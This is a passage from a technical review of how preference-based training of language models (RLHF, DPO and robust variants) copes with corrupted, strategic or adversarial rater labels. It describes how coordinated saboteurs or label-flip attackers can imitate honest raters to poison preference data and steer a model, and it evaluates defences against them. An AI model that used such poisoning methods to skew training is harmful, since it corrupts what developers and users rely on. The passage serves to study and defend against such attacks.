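Datar and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can give a satisfactory ranking for every set of true scores when at least half the voters are Byzantine. Suppose 50 honest raters choose the blood test 88% of the time, and 50 saboteurs imitate honest raters who choose painkillers 88% of the time. The ratings would be the same if the second group were honest and the first were lying. An algorithm that succeeds more than half the time in each case would therefore have to give one answer close to both sets of true scores. But the saboteurs can make those sets so different that no answer is close to both.

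Ratings alone can't distinguish saboteurs from honest raters if the saboteurs are as consistent with one another as honest raters are. The saboteurs don't need to know anything about the algorithm or hide from it. More data doesn't help, because it describes the two groups more precisely without giving any reason to trust one over the other.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) seems to contradict this. It states that its approach can in principle tolerate all but K² of the raters being adversarial, where K is the number of possible answers. With ten raters and two answers, that means six adversaries. But it assumes that the adversaries don't see the honest raters' answers and don't follow Dawid and Skene's model, and it adds that the number it can tolerate in practice depends on what other information is available. Six adversaries could rate items as an honest crowd would if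 different answers were right. They would then follow that model among themselves, and the ratings would support their answers more strongly than those of the four honest raters. Identifying the honest raters would take information from outside the ratings, such as a trusted person's own judgement of a few items. With that information, *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) needs no honest majority.

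### Raters who want to influence the result

Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example of strategic labelling with two raters and two responses that differ in two features. Rater 1 cares only about the first feature and rater 2 only about the second. Response A has half a unit of each feature, and response B has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second.

If both raters are honest, the total reward is 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so the learner picks A and rater 1 gets 0.5. But if rater 1 labels as though he also disliked the second feature exactly as much as rater 2 likes it, the two reports about that feature cancel, and only the first feature counts. The learner then picks B, and rater 1 gets 0.75 while rater 2 gets nothing.

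With more raters, misreporting can ruin the policy. In the proof described earlier, one rater exaggerates his preference about a feature that nobody cares about, reporting the strongest preference the method allows. The others all prefer the same response, but so weakly that his report outweighs theirs combined, and the learner chooses a response that is worth almost nothing to anyone. The example works only if honest preferences are much weaker than the strongest preference a rater can report. A tighter limit on each rater's influence would reduce the damage, but it would also understate the preferences of people who do feel strongly.

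A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method loses, in the worst case, at least (k − 1)/k of the average satisfaction that the best policy would provide. With ten raters, the worst-case loss is at least 90%.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. If a voting rule can produce at least three outcomes and never rewards lying, it must always follow the same voter. Suppose there are ten voters, and that voter's favourite response is worth 1 to him and almost nothing to the other nine. His second choice is worth almost 1 to him and is the others' favourite, worth 1 to each of them. The rule picks his favourite, for a total value of about 1, when his second choice would have given nearly 10. The theorem doesn't cover rules that only choose between two fixed responses,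 but these do badly whenever everyone prefers a third.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by restricting the problem to rewards that are weighted sums of known features of the response, such as thoroughness and friendliness. A rater's preferences are then a list of weights. Their method has four steps.

1. It estimates each rater's weights from that rater's labels alone.
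2. It computes a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, it takes the median of the raters' weights. Because the weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
4. It chooses the policy whose reward is highest when the medians take their least favourable values within that range.

The last step makes the method pessimistic, and using the median discourages lying. Suppose three raters give thoroughness weights of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. If the third reports 10 instead, the average rises from 0.77 to 3.77, but the median stays at 0.8. The third rater can change the median only by reporting less than 0.8, which moves the policy away from what he wants.

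With several features, a rater might still gain by conceding one feature to get what he wants on another. The paper rules this out by assuming that the policy can adjust each feature independently. The best policy then maximizes each feature whose median weight is positive and minimizes each feature whose median weight is negative. Only the sign of the median matters, and a rater who misreports his weight either leaves that sign unchanged or flips it against his own preference. The assumption rarely holds for language models. More thorough answers are usually longer, so a rater who hates long answers has a reason to lie about thoroughness. The two-rater example above also violates the assumption, because neither response has a lot of both features.

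The method is exactly strategyproof only if it knows the weights that raters report. With n labels from each rater and d features, a rater can gain on the order of √(d/n) by lying, because estimation errors can flip the sign of a median. With k raters, the policy's shortfall from the best possible satisfaction has two parts, one of order √(d/k) and one of order k·√(d/n). The second part grows with the number of raters, so keeping it constant while doubling k requires four times as many labels from each rater, or eight times as many in total. This second part remains even if all the raters have the same preferences.

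The proof of the first part assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight as the number of raters grows. That holds if the weights are spread symmetrically around their average, but not in general. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1, the average is 0.34 and the median is −0.1, however many raters there are. The method would then remove the feature because 60% of raters mildly dislike it, even though the other 40% strongly want it.

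Against saboteurs, the median acts as a separate majority vote on each feature. A coalition of less than half the raters can't reverse the sign of a weight if the honest raters agree on it, but a few saboteurs can if the honest raters are nearly evenly split. The median also can't correct a misconception that most raters share, because it is meant to find a policy that satisfies the raters, who may not agree with the expert.

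### Ordinary training rewards exaggeration

Developers usually pool everyone's labels, and a newer result describes the incentives this creates. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) also assume that rewards are weighted sums of features, and that training comparisons resemble those the model will face in use. They prove that a model trained on pooled labels gives each rater the same average benefit as picking a rater at random for each question and answering as that rater would.

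If raters label according to the Bradley–Terry model, a rater can always shift the pooled preference further in their favour by exaggerating. Suppose a rater scores the blood test 1 point above painkillers and supplies a tenth of the labels. An honest rater would choose the blood test 73% of the time. Labelling as though the gap were 3 points, the rater would choose it 95% of the time, which raises the pooled preference for it by 2.2 percentage points. A gap of 5 would raise it a little more, and any larger gap would add a further small gain, so there is no best report.

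At its most extreme, this exaggeration leads a rater to choose the blood test every time. An honest and very careful rater would do the same when asked which response is better. A method based on agreement would therefore tend to rate the exaggerator as more reliable than colleagues whose labels reflect their doubts, and would give him more weight. A developer can't tell from the labels alone whether such a rater is being strategic or careful, and might prefer not to try.

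If all raters always choose the response they prefer, exaggeration has no further effect. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training is then strategyproof, since a rater can change only which response he votes for and gains nothing by voting against the one he likes. But the labels no longer show how strongly a rater prefers a response. A rater who barely prefers painkillers counts as much as one who is certain that the patient needs a blood test.

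They show that this loss of welfare has no upper limit in the worst case, when a small group feels strongly about something and a large majority weakly disagrees. They then measured the loss on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, with 2,387 raters in the last dataset. In all four, the strategyproof method lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare, because the raters' preferences didn't have this extreme structure. People hired to label with no stake in the result may also have little reason to exaggerate. The incentive matters more where raters expect to live with the model's decisions.

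### When the outlier is honest

Every method that discounts unusual raters can silence an honest minority. Suppose most raters choose one kind of reply 80% of the time, while a smaller group sincerely prefers the other kind and chooses it 70% of the time. Dawid and Skene's model fits these ratings perfectly. It treats the majority's view as the truth and scores the smaller group as 30% accurate, like rater 3 in the first example. The weighted vote then reverses the group's labels and counts them as extra support for the view the group rejects, which does the group more harm than removing it would.

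Defenders of filtering can answer that a label deserves weight only if it expresses a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that developers should establish this before asking how to combine people's answers. On this view, a filter should remove raters who contradict themselves and keep those who consistently disagree with others. But inconsistency can be correlated with opinion. In that paper's data on harmful prompts, inconsistency was biased in one direction, and filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on some of them.

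Filtering out raters can help or hurt a learner trying to recover one expert's policy, and whether it is fair to the raters is a separate question. In the clinic example, one rater in nine who always voted for the blood test on headaches was enough to merge headaches with sprained wrists. Removing these outliers helps the two-stage learner even though they agree with the expert about headaches, because the adapter relies more on the distinction between the two conditions than on the right treatment. Removing them would hurt a learner trained only on the pooled labels, because it would lose its best raters on headaches.

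Filtering out unusual raters can also remove a distinction the adapter needs. Suppose 80% of students test 10% of headaches, whatever the time of day. The other 20% test 60% of morning headaches and 10% of the rest. The pooled preference is 20% for morning headaches and 10% for others, so the proxy policy distinguishes two groups that the expert treats differently. A filter that removes the unusual students leaves 10% for both groups, and the adapter can't restore the difference.

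A developer can also keep the minority and protect it. Wojtowicz and colleagues choose the policy with the highest average welfare among those that leave no rater below a set floor. In effect, this gives extra weight only to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. A defender of filters can reply that saboteurs would get the same protection, since the floor applies to whatever preferences people report. In the data on language models, the floor's harm came from a small number of raters, whose inclusion left everyone else worse off. A coalition could cause such harm on purpose by reporting extreme preferences.

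The ratings alone can't settle this dispute, because a sincere minority and a coordinated group of adversarial raters can produce the same labels. An expert's answers to some of the disputed comparisons would show which group agrees more with the expert, but not which group is sincere.

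## Can training tolerate bad labels without knowing who gave them?

Many preference datasets don't record who gave each label, and often each comparison has only one label. A learner can't compare raters on such data, but it can check how well each label fits the rest. If most labels favour a blood test for patients with unexplained weight loss, a label that favours painkillers for another such patient looks doubtful, even if nobody else judged that comparison. Several training methods rely on this idea. Below, ε is the share of corrupted labels, which may come from any rater.

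### Correcting for a known error rate

Suppose a known share ε of labels points the wrong way, spread evenly over all comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss that a method called robust DPO uses in this case:

((1 − ε)·ℓ − ε·ℓ′) / (1 − 2ε),

where ℓ is the DPO loss on the label as recorded and ℓ′ is the loss on the same label reversed. On average, this equals the ordinary loss on correct labels. For a comparison with many labels and ε = 10%, it amounts to the earlier correction for careless raters, which subtracts 0.1 from the pooled preference and divides by 0.8.

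Conservative DPO uses the error rate differently. As *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) explains, it replaces each hard label with a soft one. With ε = 10%, the model is trained to give the recorded choice a probability of 90%, not 100%. This stops the model from becoming too sure of any single label, but it also moves every preference closer to 50%, as reversed labels already do.

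Both methods need a value for ε, and published estimates of label error differ widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests 5–20% for most human annotation, while *PORT* (2026) cites studies reporting error rates of 20–40% in common datasets. If 10% of labels are reversed, an honest preference of 88.1% appears as 80.5%. Robust DPO with ε = 10% restores the 88.1%. With ε = 20%, the corrected preference would be 100.8%, which no policy can produce, so training would increase the reward gap without limit.

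### Dropping the labels that fit worst

An adversary has no reason to spread false labels evenly. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026), the adversary can inspect the whole dataset and change up to a share ε of the comparisons in any way, including by altering the features that describe the responses. The developer must again supply ε.

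Their method, trimmed likelihood, fits a reward function to the labels, keeps the 1 − ε share of labels that this function makes most likely, and refits to those. It repeats this until a round improves the fit by less than ε². Because the adversary may also have altered the features, the method rescales them and filters out extreme values before fitting.

A good fit to the labels doesn't guarantee a good policy, since the comparisons may provide little information about some kinds of response. Mandal and colleagues therefore prove three guarantees, which depend on what the data cover, limiting how far the learned policy's expected reward falls short of a target policy's. In the two cases with weaker coverage, the method also collects the reward functions that fit nearly as well as the best one and chooses a policy pessimistically across that set.

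| What the comparisons must cover | How the error bound grows with ε | Improvement when ε falls from 10% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature on which responses can differ | Nearly in proportion to ε | About 6 times |
| Every feature on which the target policy's responses vary | ε^(1/4) | 1.8 times |
| The same, with the target policy's average features especially well covered | √ε | 3.2 times |

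The first improvement is less than tenfold because the bound contains another factor that grows slowly as ε shrinks (the figure assumes 95% confidence). The √ε guarantee also depends on a new algorithm that returns how the best achievable reward changes as the reward function changes. The ε^(1/4) guarantee uses an existing algorithm that returns only the best achievable reward, so those changes must be estimated from many runs.

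The first guarantee has the demanding condition that the variance of the comparisons along their least-covered feature direction be at least 5ε, in suitable units. For example, if single responses are described by 100 features and each response's feature vector has length at most 1, the squared length of the difference between two vectors is at most 4. The variance along the least-covered of the 100 directions is then at most 4/100, or 0.04, so the guarantee applies only if ε is at most 0.8%.

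The only experiment so far is a preliminary simulation in a grid world with linear rewards. Mandal and colleagues leave tests on language models to future work.

### An offset for each label

Trimming either keeps a label or drops it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* proposes a softer method, R³M, which keeps every label but limits its influence. It gives each comparison its own offset δ and adds this to the reward gap. Let Δ be the model's reward gap in favour of the response the rater chose. The loss on that label is

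−log σ(Δ + δ) + λ·|δ|.

A positive offset makes a badly fitting label less surprising, and λ sets the price of doing so. Raising δ slightly lowers the first term at the rate 1 − σ(Δ + δ) and raises the second at the rate λ. If 1 − σ(Δ) is no more than λ, the best offset is therefore zero. Otherwise δ should rise until 1 − σ(Δ + δ) equals λ, which gives

δ = log(1/λ − 1) − Δ.

This matches the formula in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*. The quantity 1 − σ(Δ + δ) is also the label's weight in training updates to the reward model, so no label's weight can exceed λ.

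If λ = 0.2 and a label contradicts the model's current rewards by a gap of 3, the label's pull is 0.95 without an offset. The best offset, 1.39 + 3 = 4.39, reduces the pull to 0.2. A label that agrees with the model by the same gap has a pull of 0.05 and gets no offset.

The paper also proves an upper bound on the average squared error of the estimated reward gaps. With n labels, of which s are corrupted, and m combinations of prompt and response, the bound is a constant times (4s + C₀·m)/n, where C₀ is another constant. It guarantees that the error shrinks to zero only if s grows more slowly than n, as when s rises from 100 to 1,000 while n rises from 10,000 to a million. If adversarial raters supply 5% of the labels, s grows in proportion to n, and the bound never falls below a fixed, high level. Even with the paper's limits on rewards and disturbances both set to 1, the bound exceeds the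 largest possible error once about 0.3% of labels are corrupted.

The theorem also doesn't show that offsets help. It sets λ = 1/n in a loss that averages the first term over the n labels but sums the penalties, which for a single label is the same as λ = 1 in the formula above. Raising an offset then increases the penalty at a rate of 1 but lowers the first term at a rate below 1, so every offset stays at zero. The guarantee therefore applies to ordinary training without offsets, and the evidence for R³M has to come from its experiments, which used smaller penalties.

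Some of these experiments trained simulated robots on artificial labels. In the harshest setting, the researchers reversed the 25% of labels with the largest reward differences. Performance, as a share of that achieved with the true reward, rose from 9% with ordinary training to 21% with R³M on one task, from 21% to 26% on another and from 8% to 16% on the third. The robots still performed badly with R³M. It usually helped with milder corruption too. For example, it raised performance on one task from 53% to 66% when raters made errors mainly on close decisions.

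### Estimating which labels are wrong

Another approach estimates the probability that each label is correct. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, adapt Dawid and Skene's method to language models. They assume that every comparison has a correct label and that a rater records it with probability η, the rater's reliability. If the model gives the recorded label a probability p, the chance that the label is correct is

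w = p·η / (p·η + (1 − p)·(1 − η)).

Training then gives the recorded label weight w and the reversed label weight 1 − w. A rater's new reliability is the average w over all their labels, and the two steps repeat. With η = 0.9, a label that contradicts the model by a reward gap of 2 has a 55% chance of being correct. At a gap of 4 the chance is 14%, so training mostly pushes the model towards the reversed label.

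RE-PO can use rater identities but doesn't require them. If a dataset has none, it treats all labels as coming from one rater with a single reliability. If identities are available, it estimates each rater's reliability separately. The raters don't need to have judged the same comparisons, because RE-PO checks their labels against the model's predictions.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) let the error rate depend on the comparison instead of the rater. Their method, FA-DPO, uses no rater identities. It uses the length of the responses, how predictable their text is to the model, and the model's current reward gap to predict the chance that a label is reversed. Training alternates between this predictor and the language model.

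The next table shows the results of applying the methods to unlimited labels on one comparison, where honest raters prefer one option 88.1% of the time. R³M uses λ = 0.5. The other methods assume a 10% error rate, which is held fixed for RE-PO and FA-DPO.

| Method | Result with no bad labels | Result with 10% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.1% | 80.5% |
| Conservative DPO | 80.5% | 74.4% |
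| Robust DPO, RE-PO or FA-DPO | 97.6% | 88.1% |
| Trimmed likelihood | 97.9% | 89.4% |
| R³M | 93.2% | 87.9% |

Every correction except conservative DPO works well when its assumption is right and overcorrects when there is nothing to correct. An honest rater picks the worse response 12% of the time when the two responses differ in reward by 2, and these methods can't distinguish such labels from false ones.

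RE-PO and FA-DPO normally estimate the error rate, but they can't do so from one comparison. A pooled preference of 80.5% fits an honest preference of 88.1% with 10% errors as well as an honest 80.5% with none, so both methods have to rely on regularities across many comparisons. FA-DPO's loss also stays the same if the model's preference and the estimated reliability of the label both reverse, so raters who mislabel long answers look the same as raters who sincerely dislike them.

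### Results on language models

Each row of this table compares a method with ordinary DPO on the same data. Win rate is the share of the trained model's responses that an AI judge prefers to a reference model's, and accuracy is the share of clean test comparisons that the trained model ranks correctly.

| Method and model | Training data | Labels reversed by the researchers | Measure | Ordinary DPO | With the method |
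|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R³M, Llama-2 7B | HH dialogues | None | Win rate | 59.9% | 64.1% |
| R³M, Llama-2 7B | Reddit summaries | None | Win rate | 57.7% | 62.1% |
| RE-PO, Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback prompts | None | Win rate, adjusted for length | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| RE-PO, Llama-3-8B | UltraFeedback prompts | None | Win rate, adjusted for length | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| RE-PO, Llama-3-8B | MultiPref | None | Win rate, adjusted for length | 36.7% | 41.1% |
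| FA-DPO, Pythia-1B | UltraFeedback | 40% | Accuracy | 51.9% | 70.8% |
| FA-DPO, Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | 40% | Accuracy | 65.0% | 78.9% |

The R³M tests used 800 prompts per task, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points and the gains are only suggestive. R³M gave positive offsets to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. A simpler method did slightly better than R³M on summaries, with a win rate of 62.6%. It trains a model, removes the comparisons whose two responses have similar learned rewards, and trains again, which doubles the training compute.

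RE-PO's gain of 7 points on Mistral-7B depends on its settings. Cao and colleagues tried seven other settings, varying the initial reliability and how fast the estimates change, and the gain over ordinary DPO ranged from 1.6 to 4.9 points. MultiPref is the only one of their main datasets with rater identities. RE-PO estimated that most of its 227 raters were highly reliable and a minority much less so. To check such estimates, Cao and colleagues added known amounts of noise to copies of the UltraFeedback dataset and used GPT-4o's labels to measure each copy's actual reliability. RE-PO's estimates followed these values closely.

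FA-DPO has the largest gains, but Xu and colleagues produced the errors in a way that suits the method. They scored labels with a formula based on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses, and reversed every label whose score passed a threshold. FA-DPO then predicted the errors from response lengths alone, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the true error probabilities. Real adversaries might not use length to choose which comparisons to mislabel. Without added errors, FA-DPO improved Pythia-1B's accuracy on UltraFeedback from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate was no better than ordinary DPO's.

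The same experiment shows that assuming errors are evenly spread can lower accuracy. With 40% of labels reversed, robust DPO reached 47.7% accuracy on Pythia-1B, lower than ordinary DPO.

### Using the model to judge its own labels

In trimming, R³M, RE-PO and FA-DPO, the labels train the model, and the model's predictions in turn determine which labels count for less. At the start of RE-PO's training, the model's predictions tend to be near 50%, so every label has about the same weight. As the model learns the most common pattern, labels that contradict it lose weight, which strengthens the pattern further. This works if the most common pattern is correct.

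In an earlier example, a coalition of 60% of raters lowered the pooled preference for the blood test on prompt B from 95.3% to 38.1%. With a fixed reliability of 90%, RE-PO would lower it further, to 35.1%, because the honest labels now fit worse than the coalition's.

Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO finds each rater's true reliability, but only if the model's predictions already match the correct preferences. They warn that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to trust the wrong labels, but report that they didn't see this with the strong models they used. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) later found in *PLC-DPO* that RE-PO lost to ordinary DPO on six of seven benchmarks with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model but beat it on six of seven with the 1.5-billion-parameter version. They didn't establish why, and they were testing RE-PO as a rival to their own method.

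PLC-DPO sorts labels into correct, reversed and uninformative, using the model's own reward gaps. It trains with ordinary DPO at first, then phases in the corrections, applying them most strongly where confidence in the sorting is highest. It also treats the sorting as fixed during each update, so the model can't reduce its loss by reclassifying a label. PLC-DPO beat ordinary DPO on all seven benchmarks with the larger Qwen model, with win rates of 58% to 77%. Training FA-DPO's error predictor first also helped, raising accuracy from 85% to 99% in one test with 20% of labels reversed. These precautions make early mistakes less likely to reinforce themselves, but they add no independent evidence about which labels are right.

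Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, avoid the circular step by ignoring how well a label fits. For a policy built on a weighted sum of fixed features, reversing a label changes the training gradient by an amount that depends only on how much the two responses' features differ. Before training, their method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons where a reversal could do the most damage. This also discards correct labels, often from the comparisons between the most different responses.

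The guarantee for Trim-K doesn't show that the method is safer than ordinary DPO. Suppose reversing any label would do equal damage, and the adversary reverses 10% of them. The simplest of the paper's bounds on total gradient error is then about three times the worst case for ordinary DPO, mainly because the bound allows for the loss of correct labels. Yang and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't rank methods. In their experiments on three preference datasets, removing comparisons helped most when the attacker concentrated on the most influential ones.

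Labels can also be checked by a model that did not learn from them. *PORT* describes Filtered DPO, which scores each comparison with a separate, previously trained reward model and removes those with small reward gaps. But that reward model also learned from someone's labels, and if those came from student doctors, its scores would reflect their misconceptions.

### Recovering honest proxies instead of the expert

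If one of these methods removed the effect of every bad label, the learner would end up with the proxy policy that the honest raters' labels imply. If those raters are the student doctors from the clinic, the learner would still need expert labels and an adapter to reach the expert's policy.

Looking for badly fitting labels can even move the policy further from the expert's. One in ten of the students' labels on headaches favours the blood test. If the assumed error rate is 10%, robust DPO treats all of these labels as errors and cancels them out, since (0.1 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0. But these labels agree with the expert, who usually recommends the test.

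Overcorrection can also violate the shared level sets condition. If honest raters favour the blood test 95% of the time on one group of prompts and 98% on another, the same correction pushes both towards 100%. The proxy policy then loses the distinction between the two groups that the original labels contained.

These methods also can't reliably separate groups that a coalition has made look the same. In the clinic, one rater in nine could raise the pooled preference for a blood test on headaches to 20%, the same as for sprained wrists. A uniform correction of 10% changes both to 12.5%. FA-DPO could treat the two groups differently if, for example, patients with headaches wrote longer messages, but message length doesn't show which labels are false.

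The methods help the two-stage learner most when errors are evenly spread and their rate is known. If 10% of labels are reversed and the honest raters share the expert's rewards, the correction lowers the Lipschitz constant L from 2.0 to 1 for prompts with gaps near 2. It also restores the confident preferences that the reversed labels had hidden.

A small average error doesn't guarantee the Lipschitz condition. Suppose the estimated reward gaps are exact on 99% of comparisons, and the other 1% all come from prompt B, where the estimate is 2 instead of 3. The average squared error is only 0.01. But if prompt A has a true gap of 2, the proxy policy treats A and B identically, and no finite L satisfies the condition. The guarantee for R³M limits this kind of average error, and those of Mandal and colleagues limit the policy's average loss of reward.

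With full coverage, Mandal and colleagues also limit the error in the reward weights, and therefore on every prompt. That limit may still be too loose when honest proxies blur a distinction that matters to the expert. If the students tested 10% of headaches and 11% of sprained wrists, the reward gaps for the two groups would differ by only 0.11. An error of about 0.05 in each gap could erase that difference, and the adapter couldn't restore it.

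## How much can a few expert labels do to check the raters?

A few expert labels can distinguish honest raters from an equal number of saboteurs who imitate honest people with the opposite opinion, which ratings alone can't do. If one group favours the blood test 88% of the time and the other favours painkillers 88% of the time, the majority of five expert labels points to the right group with probability 98.6%. Five labels are enough because the ratings have already reduced the possible answers to two.

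### Choosing from a short list

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) built a general theory on this idea. In their semi-verified model, an unknown share α of the data is genuine, so the contamination fraction is 1 − α. The contaminated data can be anything, including the work of an adversary. The learner also has a small set of data verified as genuine.

In list-decodable learning, the learner first uses the untrusted data to make a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. This can work even when most of the data is bad, because bad data can move the answer far only if it looks different from good data, and then it forms a separate cluster. If honest raters make up 20% of the total, at most five clusters, including theirs, can be that large.

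The learner then uses the verified data to pick a candidate from the list. Charikar and colleagues expect this to take about log(m) verified points for m candidates, since each extra point cuts a wrong candidate's chance of still looking best by a roughly constant factor. A list of 1,000 candidates would need only about four times as many verified points as a list of five.

The best candidate on a short list may still be some way from the truth, however much data the learner has, because an adversary can add bad data that looks plausible. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, November 2025) shows that a longer list can fix this when estimating the mean of a normal distribution in d dimensions. To get within a distance ε of the true mean, the list needs about exp(log²(1/α)/ε²) candidates, and choosing among them takes about log²(1/α)/ε⁴ verified points,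 neither of which depends on d.

With α = 0.2, ε = 0.5 and all constants set to 1, the list has about 32,000 candidates, and choosing among them takes about 41 verified points. Averaging verified points alone would take d/ε², or 4,000 for d = 1,000 measurements. The advantage disappears when the target is very precise, and at ε = 0.05 both approaches need about 400,000 verified points.

The main obstacle is the amount of untrusted data required. At ε = 0.5, the paper's efficient algorithm would need at least 10^13,000 untrusted points. The result also concerns averages of normally distributed data, and nobody has extended it to preference labels.

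### Finding good items when most raters are hostile

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar apply the same idea to crowdsourced ratings in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*. A manager wants to find the best fraction β of a large collection of items, such as essays. At least a fraction α of the workers are reliable, meaning their ratings match the manager's on average and their errors are independent. The others can collude and may know how the reliable workers behave. The manager rates a few randomly chosen items after all the workers have finished, so the colluders can't adapt to those ratings.

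Reliable workers roughly agree on which items are best, so they form one large cluster. Two workers have seldom rated the same items, so the algorithm can't find the cluster by comparing them directly. Instead, it estimates which items each worker would put in the top share, favouring similar lists across many workers. It then scores each list against the manager's own ratings and averages the best-scoring ones.

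The chosen items are on average at most ε worse than the true best. Up to constants, this takes 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings from each worker and log(1/(αβε))/(βε²) from the manager. The table uses constants of 1, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.2.

| Reliable share α | α⁻³ | Ratings per worker | Ratings by the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 10,000 | 150 |
| 0.2 | 125 | 156,000 | 196 |

When the reliable share of workers drops from 50% to 20%, the workers' effort grows almost 16-fold, but the manager's grows by less than a third. Neither workload grows with the size of the collection. The manager's workload is close to the minimum possible, but the workers' probably isn't. The authors hope for a formula that would require about 200 ratings per worker when the reliable share is 20%.

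*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) shows that if each worker judges r yes-or-no items and reliable workers make no mistakes, the reliable share only has to exceed 1/2^r, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten items. With two items, for example, there are four possible pairs of answers. If more than a quarter of workers are reliable, more than a quarter give the correct pair. Fewer than a quarter must then give at least one of the other pairs, so the learner can rule that pair out. Doing this for every pair of items leaves a few very different solutions, and a fixed number of verified answers selects one. But the number of workers must grow roughly as n^r for n items, which means about 10³⁰ workers for 1,000 items and r = 10.

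Workers in both papers judge single items, not pairs. A developer could treat each pair of responses as one item and a vote for the first response as a rating of 1. The method of Steinhardt and colleagues would then find the pairs in which the expert most clearly prefers the first response. But it would need many votes on each pair, and preference datasets often have only one.

Their method also has trouble with honest misconceptions. Reliable workers may be harsher or more lenient than the manager, but when the manager considers one item much better than another, they must tend to prefer the same item. The student doctors fail this requirement on headaches, where their preference is the reverse of the expert's. The adapter could correct this reversal as long as the students distinguished headaches from other complaints.

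### Removing raters who contradict the expert

Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, use the expert to remove bad raters rather than to choose among candidate answers. Their algorithm learns a rule for answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient needs intensive care. A fraction α of the raters are honest, and each of them answers any given question incorrectly with probability at most η. The other raters can answer in any way.

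If 20 of 100 raters are honest and never wrong, the 80 hostile raters can cast at most 80 votes for a wrong answer, so any answer with more than 80% of the votes must be right. If honest raters sometimes err, the limit rises to 1 − (1 − η)α, where α is the fraction of raters who are honest and η is their error rate. With α = 20% and η = 1%, it is 80.2%. The algorithm uses this limit.

1. It puts a question to a random sample of raters. With α = 0.2 and 1,000 questions, the formula calls for a little over 200 raters per question.
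2. If the majority is large enough, it accepts the majority's answer. Because a sample can differ from the whole pool by chance, the algorithm requires a majority of 1 − (1 − η)α/4, which is about 95% here.
3. If the majority is smaller, it asks the expert.
4. It keeps only raters who agree with the expert on that question, and starts again with the smaller pool.
5. Once honest raters make up at least 70% of the pool, it accepts every majority.

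Hostile raters can avoid removal only by answering correctly, which makes the majority right. If all 80 vote for the wrong answer, the algorithm consults the expert and removes all of them at once. If only six do, the majority is 94%, but the algorithm still consults the expert and removes those six.

The number of expert answers needed doesn't depend on the number of questions. With η = 1%, the paper's formula guarantees that the honest share rises from 20% to 70% after about 40 expert answers. Hostile raters who all lie at once would be gone much sooner.

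In the version with pairwise comparisons, raters judge which of two cases is more likely to deserve a yes. Zeng and Shen suggest that medical residents could compare two patients' health, while specialists decide who needs intensive care. The algorithm sorts the patients by severity with Quicksort, a standard sorting method, and applies the same majority rule to every comparison. When the raters disagree too much, the expert makes the comparison and the algorithm removes everyone who disagreed with the expert. It then finds the cut-off for intensive care by repeatedly halving the sorted list, which takes about ten yes-or-no questions for 1,000 patients. This saves yes-or-no questions, but sorting 1,000 patients takes about 11,000 comparisons with about 250 raters each. On preference data, the same procedure could sort several responses to one prompt.

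The method produces a rule with a low average error, but the rule can still be wrong on rare prompts. The method also aims only to identify the better answer, whereas a policy has to match how strongly the expert prefers it. In an earlier example, a coalition of 7.5% of raters made two groups of prompts look the same without reversing any majority. Because the other 92.5% of raters were honest, this method would accept every majority and never consult the expert.

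### When honest raters disagree

Zeng and Shen's guarantee requires the honest raters' error rate, η, to be below α/16, where α is the fraction of raters who are honest. If 20% of raters are honest, those raters must be wrong less than 1.25% of the time. The limit is so low because each expert answer also removes honest raters who made a mistake, and the algorithm must remove hostile raters faster than honest ones.

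The 1.25% limit on the error rate applies to every comparison, including close ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 4.4. With a gap of 2, honest raters choose the worse response 12% of the time, almost ten times the limit.

At that error rate, the expert's answers can make the pool worse. In a pool of 200 honest raters and 800 hostile ones, about 24 honest raters choose the worse response on a question with a gap of 2. If 30 hostile raters also choose it, the majority is 94.6% of the pool, just below the required level. The expert supports the majority, so the algorithm removes the 30 hostile raters and the 24 honest ones, and the honest share falls from 20% to 18.6%. The algorithm also assumes that the expert is never wrong. An expert who follows the Bradley–Terry model would choose the worse response on this question 12% of the time, and the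 algorithm would then remove the 946 raters in the majority.

Real preference data contains many close comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a set of reward models, repeatedly found pairs so ambiguous or subjective that even trained annotators struggled to choose. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated preference probabilities in four datasets and found that in one of them, PKU, most were close to 50%. Removing raters after a single disagreement suits factual questions much better than matters of taste.

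### Test questions with known answers

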